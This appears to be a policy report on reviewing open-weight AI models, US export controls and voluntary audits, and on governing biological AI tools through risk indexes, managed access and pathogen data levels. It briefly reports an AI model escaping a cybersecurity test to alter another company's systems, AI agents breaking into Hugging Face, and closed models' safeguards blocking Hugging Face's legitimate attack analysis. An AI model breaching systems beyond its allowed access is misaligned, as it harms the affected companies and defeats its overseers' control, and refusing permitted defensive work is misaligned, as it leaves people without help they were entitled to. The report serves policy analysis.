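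The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. Tech Brew suggests one reason is that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so a voluntary review of them would achieve little. That is a good argument against testing only the unaltered model, but a tester can examine altered copies instead, as OpenAI did in its review of gpt-oss.

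The exclusion may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework, and by early December there was no public sign that it had published it or added open-weight models. There is also no sign that the institute leads the reviews. Its staff may take part, but it is in a poor position to lead them because it has no permanent head and has published no research since July.

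### What lay behind the suspension of Fable 5

Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing under the new framework. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power to require Anthropic to get an export licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

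The order allowed this because its promise not to create a licensing scheme applies to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. It is less obvious that a foreigner who uses a model on American servers has received an export, since the weights never leave those servers.

Publishing weights is closer to an ordinary export because people abroad receive the files. A developer cannot publish them online for Americans only, so a licence requirement like Anthropic's would in practice forbid publication unless the department granted the licence. Officials would have to act before the release, but no federal rule requires a developer to notify them beforehand. Khawam argues that once the weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

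### Auditors hired by the companies

In the autumn the White House approached the companies. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, and on 3 December they met officials to set dates for carrying it out. CNA reports the White House's account of what they agreed.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls |
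| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the reported commitments concerns the decision to publish weights or requires an auditor to send its findings to the safety institute or the public. Each company chooses and pays its auditor. Still, all of the companies except Anthropic have published weights, so their auditors could examine a release in advance if the companies asked.

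A government could instead require developers to have the institute test their models, without letting it block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined a proposal of this kind. Under the proposal, a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to test models on time. The proposal relied on private assessors, an industry that does not yet exist. The think tank suggested that government testers could be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five leading developers to cover.

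### Whether open weights need review most

Excluding open-weight models is hard to defend if a review is meant to catch dangers before they spread, because weights cannot be recalled once they are released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for compulsory government reviews of both open-weight and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

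During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this in August and planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that it makes no sense to exempt the newer model from the testing that the older one needed.

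Supporters of open weights accept that nobody can recall them once they are released, but think restricting them is more dangerous. In an August letter on open weights, Microsoft (2026) argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. Hugging Face needed such a model when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack, so its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

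That is a strong argument against a ban, but a much weaker one against a review that takes a few weeks and usually ends in publication. CAISI took 22 days to test GLM-5.2, so a 30-day limit is realistic for one model at a time. Hostile retraining like OpenAI's could take longer, and the institute would have to start before the developer had finished the model.

### Foreign rivals and smaller developers

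An American review would do little about Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, because it relies on companies that choose to cooperate. Officials have considered other measures for those models, such as requiring American companies that host them to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

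If the US government delayed American open-weight models while Chinese ones came out freely, more people might use the Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute reports that by April 2026, Chinese developers' models already accounted for more than 45% of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many models. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to President Biden, told Axios that exempting open weights from review could also give Chinese companies a boost.

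NTIA's test could limit the damage. Delaying an American model that is no better at hacking than Kimi K3 would protect almost nobody, because anyone can already use Kimi K3. The case for review is much stronger when a model would be clearly better at something dangerous than any model whose weights are already published. Only a few American models would need review at any time, and most small developers would never have to go through it.

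Small developers have a different complaint about the present framework. Only a handful of companies were present when officials explained it, according to Nolan, and some makers of open-weight models do not know whether they could submit a model for review. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, but the exemption spares them the delay and expense of a review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private. That is an exaggeration, since no law compels anyone to take part, but a company that depends on government contracts may feel it has little choice.

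### Keeping the rules secret

Officials defend the secrecy by citing national security and the framework's unfinished state. Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models on published test questions, and attackers could learn from them what the NSA worries about. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Mitchell there was no good reason to hide how the programme itself works.

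*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a left-right coalition of critics that wants the framework's text published. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom of information request for it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is co-sponsoring a bill that would move oversight to a civilian-led framework.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argues that the framework must stay flexible and that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, The Straits Times reports. Such rapid change is a reason to revise the rules often, and the government could publish each revision. It could also disclose which models the rules cover, who reviews them, how long a review may take and what can follow from a bad result, while keeping the test questions classified. Without this information, developers cannot tell whether to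 expect a review, and outsiders cannot tell whether a model got an easier review because of its developer's connections to the White House.

### Free speech

A compulsory review that could block publication would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment makes it very difficult for the government to stop publication in advance, a practice lawyers call prior restraint.

The best-known precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program he had written and a paper about it, but the State Department refused him permission under export rules. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, Bernstein won in a district court, which held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the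 case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case is therefore a weaker precedent than supporters of open weights sometimes suggest.

It is also uncertain whether weights are like source code. Programmers write source code and can read it, while training produces weights, and nobody can read billions of them. Another Lawfare article argues, however, that language models are made from human expression and have a good claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling need and use the least restrictive means. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that weights may have some protection but denies that this rules out safety laws in general.

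In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for courts to settle the question. These protections could follow American law on film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. A reviewer of weights could likewise have 30 days to decide and have to persuade a judge before blocking publication. If it did neither, the developer could publish. The Institute for Security and Technology saw a similar deadline as a weakness, but such a deadline might let a compulsory scheme survive in court.

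A voluntary review, or a compulsory test whose result cannot stop a release, raises far fewer problems of this kind. An order like the one Anthropic received would be much more vulnerable to challenge if the Commerce Department applied it to weights a developer was about to publish.

### Regular releases in return for review

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, wants to use review to get more American weights published. Leading developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together on security threats. The institute would limit this protection to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

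This answers the worry about China better than an exemption does, because it gives customers an American alternative they can plan for. It also gives developers a reason to accept the evaluation. But it would mostly benefit the largest companies, which have the most to gain from the antitrust protection. A company with a release date to meet would also press its evaluator for a quick pass.

The plan also depends on finding models that are strong enough to beat the Chinese ones and still safe to publish. The Manhattan Institute believes such models exist but admits that the range may be narrow. An older model that only matches Kimi K3 would add little risk but give customers little reason to switch. A much better model would attract them, but if it was better at programming, it would probably be better at hacking too. The range is wider for models that improve on price, languages or resistance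 to hijacking.

Özcan and colleagues would let developers share a more capable model under conditions, with access restricted where there was a credible threat of misuse. A developer whose model failed the evaluation could then offer the model on its own servers or to approved users, and resubmit it once open-weight models elsewhere had caught up, provided it stayed below the absolute limit.

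## Tracking biological AI models by what they can do

The American review framework focuses on closed models and hacking, so it would miss most biological AI models, which are small, open and rarely related to computer security. These models learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences, and many come from university laboratories. To find the dangerous ones, a government has to look at what each model can do.

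A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. Protein design tools work in reverse. In an example from the *biosecurity statements repository*, an online catalogue, a user enters a three-dimensional structure and gets back amino acid sequences that should produce it. Genome models learn patterns in DNA and can estimate the effect of a mutation or write new stretches of DNA.

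*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how researchers used generative models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They then made working viruses from the designs, which killed *E. coli* in the laboratory. A virus that infects people would be much harder to design because it has to interact with human cells and an immune system, and nobody has the data to model all of these interactions.

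These tools are already useful in medicine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, mentions a model that suggested a new hypothesis about cancer cells that could lead to a treatment. A model that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity could help a vaccine maker keep up with the virus, but it could also help someone make the vaccine fail.

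### Why rules for chatbots miss them

Compute thresholds catch very few biological models. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead's 2024 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found three known models above the 10²³ FLOP threshold in President Biden's since-revoked executive order. One of them, Galactica, was trained mostly on scientific text, so it may not have counted as a biological model.

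A protein model with 650 million parameters, trained on a trillion amino acids, shows how far below the limit a useful tool can be. These figures are close to those for a popular version of Meta's ESM-2. If each amino acid is one token, the usual formula gives

6 × (650 × 10⁶) × 10¹² = 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 4% of 10²³. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the training would cost about $5,400, which many university departments could afford. The formula also suits language models better than structure predictors. Some structure predictors use far more computation per parameter, so an outsider who relied on the formula could badly underestimate their compute.

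A compute threshold low enough to catch every worrying biological tool would also catch hundreds of harmless ones. Halstead expects compute to be a less reliable guide for these tools because they vary so much. Two language models trained with the same compute usually have similar abilities, but a model of plant enzymes and a model of viral mutations could use the same compute and pose very different risks.

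Refusals, the main safeguard in chatbots, do not work for biological models either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models have no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request. A protein design tool takes a shape and returns a sequence, and the shape does not reveal what the user wants the protein for. The same review finds that developers often make powerful tools open by default, without deliberately assessing the risk. Biologists have strong norms of sharing their work, and Halstead writes that users can download, modify and run the vast majority of the most advanced tools.

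The developers are also hard to reach. A government can gather the makers of the leading chatbots in one room, but Zakaria's map of biological tools covers 76 countries. General lists of AI models also omit some of these tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a weekend hackathon, compared two databases kept by Epoch AI. The protein engineering database included three later versions of RFdiffusion, a well-known design tool, but the general database had only the original. A hackathon project is weak evidence, but anyone can repeat this comparison.

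For now, users need to know both biology and programming, which keeps most beginners out. AI agents could weaken this protection by choosing a tool, writing the code to run it and explaining the results in plain language. Halstead thought in 2024 that such systems were not yet good enough to empower a novice, but general models have improved a great deal since. An unchanged biological tool can therefore become more dangerous if a later chatbot makes it easier to use.

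### The advice to read before testing

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a way to monitor these tools without running them. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, recommended that the British institute regularly review the scientific literature and consult experts about the whole range of biological tools. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent department, would lead the work.

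Smith and colleagues thought evaluations were not yet a practical way to assess biological tools. Halstead explains that chatbot testers usually want to know whether the model can teach a beginner something experts already know, so they can check its answers against existing knowledge. But testing a biological tool may mean finding out whether it can produce something nobody knows, such as the design of a deadlier virus. A successful test would create the hazard the tester feared, and confirming the result would require making the virus. A literature review avoids this because it uses only published research.

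The Centre preferred regular reviews to a law. Smith and colleagues argued that nobody yet understood the risks or the possible safeguards well enough to decide what a law should cover, and they did not want to hold back useful research. Through the reviews, officials would learn which tools needed rules and gain some of the skills to enforce them later. The Centre also wanted voluntary guidelines for developers and public money for research on safeguards, such as tools that reject inputs about pathogens with high pandemic risk. Such a safeguard could work on a company's server, but users of an open tool could remove it.

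Halstead recommends the same kind of review and describes it in more detail. Officials would list dangerous abilities, estimate the risk from each, and look for published evidence that released models have these abilities. Worrying results could lead to closer study, guidance for developers or new legal requirements. He thinks governments may eventually need to approve the riskiest tools before publication.

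He also proposes requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen every order for dangerous sequences. This would work whichever design tool someone used, because the check comes when a design is about to be physically made. Halstead warned that design tools might one day get round such screening. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers have since shown that AI-designed protein sequences could get past the software DNA companies used, and that the discovery prompted work on better detection.

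The agreement between the Centre and GovAI is weaker evidence than it looks. Halstead cites the Centre's work, and three of that work's four authors commented on his drafts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, makes the same recommendation and also cites the Centre. All three publications rest largely on the same argument, which is a good one.

A literature review can start only after a model is released, and it may miss harmful capabilities. Scientists who publish a tool want to show that it works, and they rarely report how well it would do something harmful. A company may publish nothing. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies of misuse were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency.

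### How the Global Risk Index chose its tools

In 2025 the Centre and the research organisation RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which applies much of the 2024 advice. The team began with eight categories of tool.

| Category | An ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Viral vector design | Altering viruses to carry genes safely into a patient's cells |
| Protein engineering | Designing enzymes and antibodies |
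| Small biomolecule design | Finding new drugs |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Planning changes to crops or industrial microbes |
| Pathogen property prediction | Judging which new variants of a virus may spread |
| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Working out which species a virus can infect |
| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Choosing which part of a virus to put in a vaccine |
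| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Planning laboratory work and running it with robots |

A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The team judged that 367 of them might have frontier capabilities. It chose 57 for full assessment, aiming to cover different tasks, designs and misuse-relevant abilities within each category.

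RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as red, meaning high concern, 15 as amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case, and 29 as needing no immediate action. Several of the red tools could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Manlangit and colleagues report that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action.

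The red tools make up 23% of those assessed, but the share of all biological tools that are highly dangerous could be much lower, because the team deliberately picked advanced tools. If none of the other 1,074 deserved a red rating, the share would be about 1%. The true figure is unknown because nobody has assessed those tools in the same depth.

Many of the most worrying tools cannot be recalled because they are already fully open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts this share at 61.5% of high-risk tools, which matches eight of the 13. The other five matter more for an institute with limited time, because their developers may still control the weights or part of the code. Only 3% of 375 biological tools, or about 11, had any safeguards, according to the same report.

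### From scores to colours

The index assesses each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities (what it could contribute to harm), maturity (how far its development has got) and availability (how easily other people can obtain it). The team combined these into a single score, used to decide whether to recommend action. The team also recorded when and where each tool appeared, and mapped where it might fit into the steps leading to misuse.

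Zakaria's slides name the criteria without giving the arithmetic, so the example below uses an invented scale and an invented tool. PetalDesign designs pigment proteins that give garden flowers new colours. Its capability score runs from 0 to 3, and its maturity and availability scores from 1 to 3:

score = capability × (maturity + availability)

The highest possible score is 18. Suppose a tool is amber from 6 and red from 12.

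| Version of PetalDesign | Capability | Maturity | Availability | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, fully open, works only on flower pigments | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | No action |
| Prototype that can also design a few other proteins, kept in one laboratory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No action |
| Finished version of that prototype, for checked users only | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | No action |
| The same finished version, fully open | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Amber |

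The last two versions have the same abilities, and one is rated amber only because access to it is wider. The amber rating would be a reason for an expert to read the paper properly, and the expert would probably decide that PetalDesign is harmless.

Multiplying by capability keeps a tool from scoring high just because it is finished and easy to download. If the assessors added the three numbers instead, the version that works only on flower pigments would get 6 out of 9. A mature tool with a capability of 3 would still be red if only one laboratory had it, because 3 × (3 + 1) = 12. That seems right, since someone could steal the tool or the laboratory could publish it.

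The index does not measure marginal risk, so two tools with the same dangerous ability could both be rated red even if one was already freely available. It also does not weigh benefits. Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis, threat modelling and deeper testing of the priority tools among the improvements for future assessments. The Centre's doubts about evaluations in 2024 do not rule out such testing, because testing 13 tools under strict security is far more practical than testing 1,131.

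### What RAND is building next

The index is already going out of date, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research and every category was growing quickly. RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory to keep the assessments up to date. RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* lists the project under 1 June 2026 and calls it a "continuously updated" platform, but the project's page describes most of it in the future tense. There was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026.

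| Part | Status in 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index | Finished in 2025 | Gives one-off ratings of 57 tools |
| Automated web searches | Planned for "eventually" | Find new tools almost as soon as they appear |
| Triage by a language model | Planned | Read technical descriptions and pick out tools for experts |
| Expert review | Done once for the index; planned as a continuing service | Judge capability, accessibility and potential for misuse |
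| Public website | Planned | Show summaries and charts |
| Restricted dashboards | Planned | Give trusted government users the detailed assessments |
| Calculator | Planned | Help developers assess their own tools |

Automation would help most with reading papers. A literature search found nearly 80% of the tools in the index, and a language model can read a thousand abstracts in an hour. But it can judge a tool only by how its developers describe it. A paper on a model that predicts how mutations affect binding to human cells may read like any other paper on protein chemistry, and a developer who wanted to avoid attention could describe the model blandly.

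Missing a worrying tool is worse than wasting an hour of an expert's time, so the triage should pass on anything doubtful. Suppose 500 new tools appear in a year and 20 of them deserve a red or amber rating. A system that caught 90% of these and wrongly passed on 20% of the others would send experts 18 worrying tools and 96 harmless ones. A small team could manage that load of about two tools a week, but the system would still miss two worrying tools a year. Experts could estimate the number of misses by reviewing a random sample of the rejected tools.

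The calculator is the only part designed to influence a decision before release. A developer would enter a model's characteristics and the planned form of access, then receive a risk estimate and links to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate. Developers could change their answers to get a lower estimate, but the calculator would still be useful if it showed them that limiting access to vetted users carried a much lower estimated risk than a public download. A biologist who has never thought about misuse may benefit more from briefly using the calculator than from reading a long policy report.

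### Whether to name the risky tools

The index does not name its 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate effort not to spread dangerous information, and Halstead thought governments should keep the results of literature reviews private. A public list of the 13 red tools would save a would-be attacker the work of finding and comparing them, and most are free to download.

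The names would be of little help to an attacker trained in virology, who can already find the leading tools in scientific journals. They would be more useful to someone with less training who planned to leave the technical work to an AI agent and needed to know which tool to ask for. Attackers of this kind may become more common as agents improve, which strengthens the case for secrecy.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A developer who does not know that its tool is rated red has no reason to restrict the next version, and a university that does not know a project is on the list cannot ask hard questions about it. Outsiders also cannot check the ratings, so if the team had misread a paper and rated a harmless tool red, nobody who knew the tool could object.

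An institute could avoid most of these drawbacks by telling each developer its rating in private and asking for corrections. It could also share the full list with other governments and have a few independent scientists rate the tools again. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, offers a method for making decisions about hazardous information like this.

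Even a list without names can reveal which tools are red. The 57 tools come from 24 countries and eight categories, so an average category has about seven tools and an average country fewer than three. If a chart groups red tools by country and category, some cells might match only one tool. The public website should combine small groups or leave them out.

### How far to trust the ratings

A red rating records what a group of experts think the literature shows. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded in December 2024 that the available research did not show an immediate risk from the language models or biological tools of the time. Within a year, the index found 13 tools of high concern. The findings differ partly because there were new tools, and partly because the index identifies tools that deserve a closer look, which may not pose an immediate risk.

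Experts may also disagree with each other, and simple percentages can hide how much. Suppose two of them independently rate the 57 tools and give the same colour to 42, or 74%. If both used the colours as often as the index did, they would agree on about 38% by chance:

(29/57)² + (15/57)² + (13/57)² ≈ 0.38

Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

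(0.74 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.58

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 74% agreement is only moderately good. Zakaria's slides include no such figure. An institute that used the ratings to choose which laboratories to contact should ask for one, and for a note of which tools fell close to a boundary.

Reporting ranges would also help. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents its author's estimates of deaths from attacks by lone individuals alongside those of six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. It gives low, middle and high estimates instead of a single number, and calls for better underlying evidence. An index could do the same on a smaller scale by reporting that a tool is rated amber but that two of its five reviewers rated it red.

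Even if the experts agreed more often, they could still be wrong, because they read the same papers and could make the same mistakes. Testers could check a few ratings by trying the tools on harmless substitutes, such as proteins from viruses that do not infect people. If tools rated red did no better on these tasks than tools rated amber, the assessors would need to reconsider how they judge capability.

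### Who should keep the list

The Centre first wanted the British government to do this work, then did it with RAND Europe instead. Halstead reported in 2024 that the British institute was supporting some research on biological tools but had published little about it, so the government may have unpublished assessments.

A state institute can combine the ratings with intelligence about who is trying to make weapons, keep the names on classified computers, and arrange dangerous tests in secure government laboratories. But governments change their priorities. The White House told CAISI to halt its public assessments in June 2026, and a public index run by CAISI could have stopped with them. Foreign developers may also be reluctant to tell one country's security officials what their tools can do, especially if they suspect that the country wants the tools for itself.

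Outside bodies can publish against a government's wishes, and scientists in many countries may find them easier to talk to. They can also bring senior people together. In February 2025 NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in which leaders responded to a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with AI. NTI then published recommendations. If two outside bodies rated tools separately, each could catch some of the other's mistakes. But such bodies can lose their grants, and they can't require laboratories to answer their questions.

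Splitting the work between an outside body and the state institute makes more sense than giving it all to one of them. The outside body could run the searches, rate the tools and publish the trends. The institute would hold the full list of names, test the few tools that justified the danger of testing, and contact their developers. The government would pay for part of the outside body's work under a contract that required a complete copy of its records every few months. Officials would then still have the list if the outside body lost its funding, and the outside body could keep publishing summaries if a minister stopped the institute from publishing.

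## Deciding whether to release biological weights, code and data

A list of worrying tools helps an institute decide where to look, but someone still has to decide what to publish each time a laboratory finishes a new model. The best-documented example of such a decision is the release of Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. Its developers published almost everything and explained what they had left out.

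### What the developers of Evo 2 published

Evo 2 was trained on the DNA of more than 100,000 species and can process up to a million nucleotides (the letters of DNA) at once. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (February 2025) announced that the team was sharing the model's weights, its training data, and the code for training and running it.

Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports more than 88,000 downloads from the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 100,000 from Hugging Face. It also reports more than 48,000 downloads of the training data. Researchers used the model to design bacteriophages, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked.

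Evo 2 is much larger than most biological models. The biggest version has 40 billion parameters, and the training data came to 9.3 trillion nucleotides. Evo 2's architecture differs from that of an ordinary language model, so the usual formula gives only a rough figure:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 22 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order, which no longer applied when Arc released the model.

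For safety reasons, the developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) out of Evo 2's training data. Their tests found that this made it worse at modelling human viruses. Arc Institute reports that when testers asked it for proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". The 2025 announcement described the exclusion more broadly, as covering pathogens of humans and other complex organisms. That would include bacteria, but the later account mentions only viruses.

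*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites early evidence that leaving data out of training may not protect a model for long once its weights are public.

Leaving data out can also hinder legitimate research. Someone developing a vaccine against a human virus gets less help from Evo 2 than from a model trained on such viruses. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that this approach requires developers to exclude large swaths of data. But the harm to other uses may be small. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) reports that the developers of ESM3, a protein model, compared versions trained with and without worrying viral data, and that excluding the data did not unduly harm the model's performance on other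 proteins.

### Why weights, code and data need separate decisions

In January 2026 NTI published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Managed access means giving a model only to vetted users or under set conditions. The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. It treats a model's code, data and weights separately. For example, a journal's reviewers may need only the code to judge a new method.

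Withholding only the weights works better for models that are expensive to train than for cheap ones, because anyone with the code and data can pay to train a replacement. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the estimated compute for Evo 2 would cost about $3 million. Arc says it used more than 2,000 of these chips for several months, and using 2,000 for three months would cost nearly $9 million. Withholding only the weights would achieve almost nothing for the small protein model, which costs about $5,400 to train.

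A developer can also keep the weights, code and data private and let people use the model through an API. This preserves the developer's control and helps biologists who lack the equipment or programming skills to run the model themselves, so a hosted model can reach more legitimate users than a downloadable one.

### NTI's four levels of risk

Carter and Butchello match the checks on users to a tool's risk. Hosting the model on the developer's own servers lowers the required check by one level.

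| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy and is unlikely to work on others | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
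| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

A developer would choose the level by judging how much the tool could contribute to misuse, using categories from the Global Risk Index. Three things could raise the level: new experimental data that nobody else has, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms.

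To identify a legitimate user at level 2, the developer would check an email address or phone number and confirm that the person belongs to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, it would also hold a video call or check an identity document, and look for signs of scientific work such as publications. At level 4, it would read the project's funding documents or speak to a colleague who knows the plans. Companies already make similar checks before they sell synthetic DNA.

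People at new or poor institutions, especially in developing countries, could find access checks harder to pass. Carter and Butchello therefore want flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to make the decisions.

Evo 2 was close to the level 2 example when it came out. Under the framework, anyone could have used it through a website, but only identifiable people with a suitable affiliation could have downloaded the weights. Carter and Butchello say that laboratory validation of new designs may justify a higher level, so the working bacteriophages have since removed one reason for calling Evo 2 low risk. Bacteriophages do not infect people, so this is weak evidence of danger to humans.

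### What developers, funders and hosts would have to do

Developers would think about the risk level before training a model, so that they could budget for an API if they needed one. They would then apply the access conditions for that level and share what they learned. A level 1 model could have an ordinary open-source licence, a level 2 licence would allow sharing only with other legitimate users, and licences for levels 3 and 4 would forbid sharing. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked despite its licence, so keeping the weights of the riskiest models on a protected server that users cannot copy from would be safer.

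Funders would offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and would pay for new hosting platforms, standard licences and methods of assessing risk. Hosts would publish their criteria for accepting users, apply them consistently, and make tools easy to find, compare and maintain. *Know your scientist*, a proposal modelled on banks' checks against money laundering, would have research institutions vouch for users. Hosts could require such vouching in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

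All of this is voluntary, and the developer assigns the risk level. A laboratory that wants to publish its weights therefore has a reason to choose level 1. Carter and Butchello admit that there are no established best practices for assigning levels and that many developers cannot get expert help. A safety institute could help by answering developers' questions privately and publishing worked examples, using harmless models where a real one would reveal too much.

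### Five levels for data

Access rules for models do not cover the data someone could use to train a new one. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed Biosecurity Data Levels in *Science* and set out what would belong in each. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controlling such data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Conditions of access |
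|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity and a physical security key |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
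| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Advance screening of users, with the strictest monitoring |

The numbering differs from NTI's, where level 1 means no restriction. Here, level 1 data is already under control.

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers analyse English health records this way. But training a large model needs far more computing power than most health research, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that existing examples do not show the method works at that scale.

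The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs a certain kind of data to gain the corresponding ability. For the higher levels, this means assuming that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone. Results from Evo 2 and ESM3 support the general point that training data matters. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models make useful predictions from sequences without such measurements. If larger models do this well, the boundary between levels 1 and 3 will be in the wrong place.

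Level 1 also looks too broad. It covers sequences from every virus that infects a eukaryote, so a plant scientist who sequences a new tomato virus would have to put the result behind a login, with very little benefit to human safety. A narrower rule could start with viruses that infect mammals or birds.

### Who would decide about the data

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the detailed rules. Before collecting data, the scientist in charge of a project would use a simple tool to choose a level, and a local or regional committee would review the choice by a fixed deadline. The board itself would examine the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

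Bloomfield and colleagues want this independence because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has overseen much of American biology while also being its largest funder, which they think gives too much authority to people with an interest in the research. NIH rules also generally bind only those who take its money, whereas the new rules would cover private companies. The NIH could still issue a first version of the rules if Congress were slow to act.

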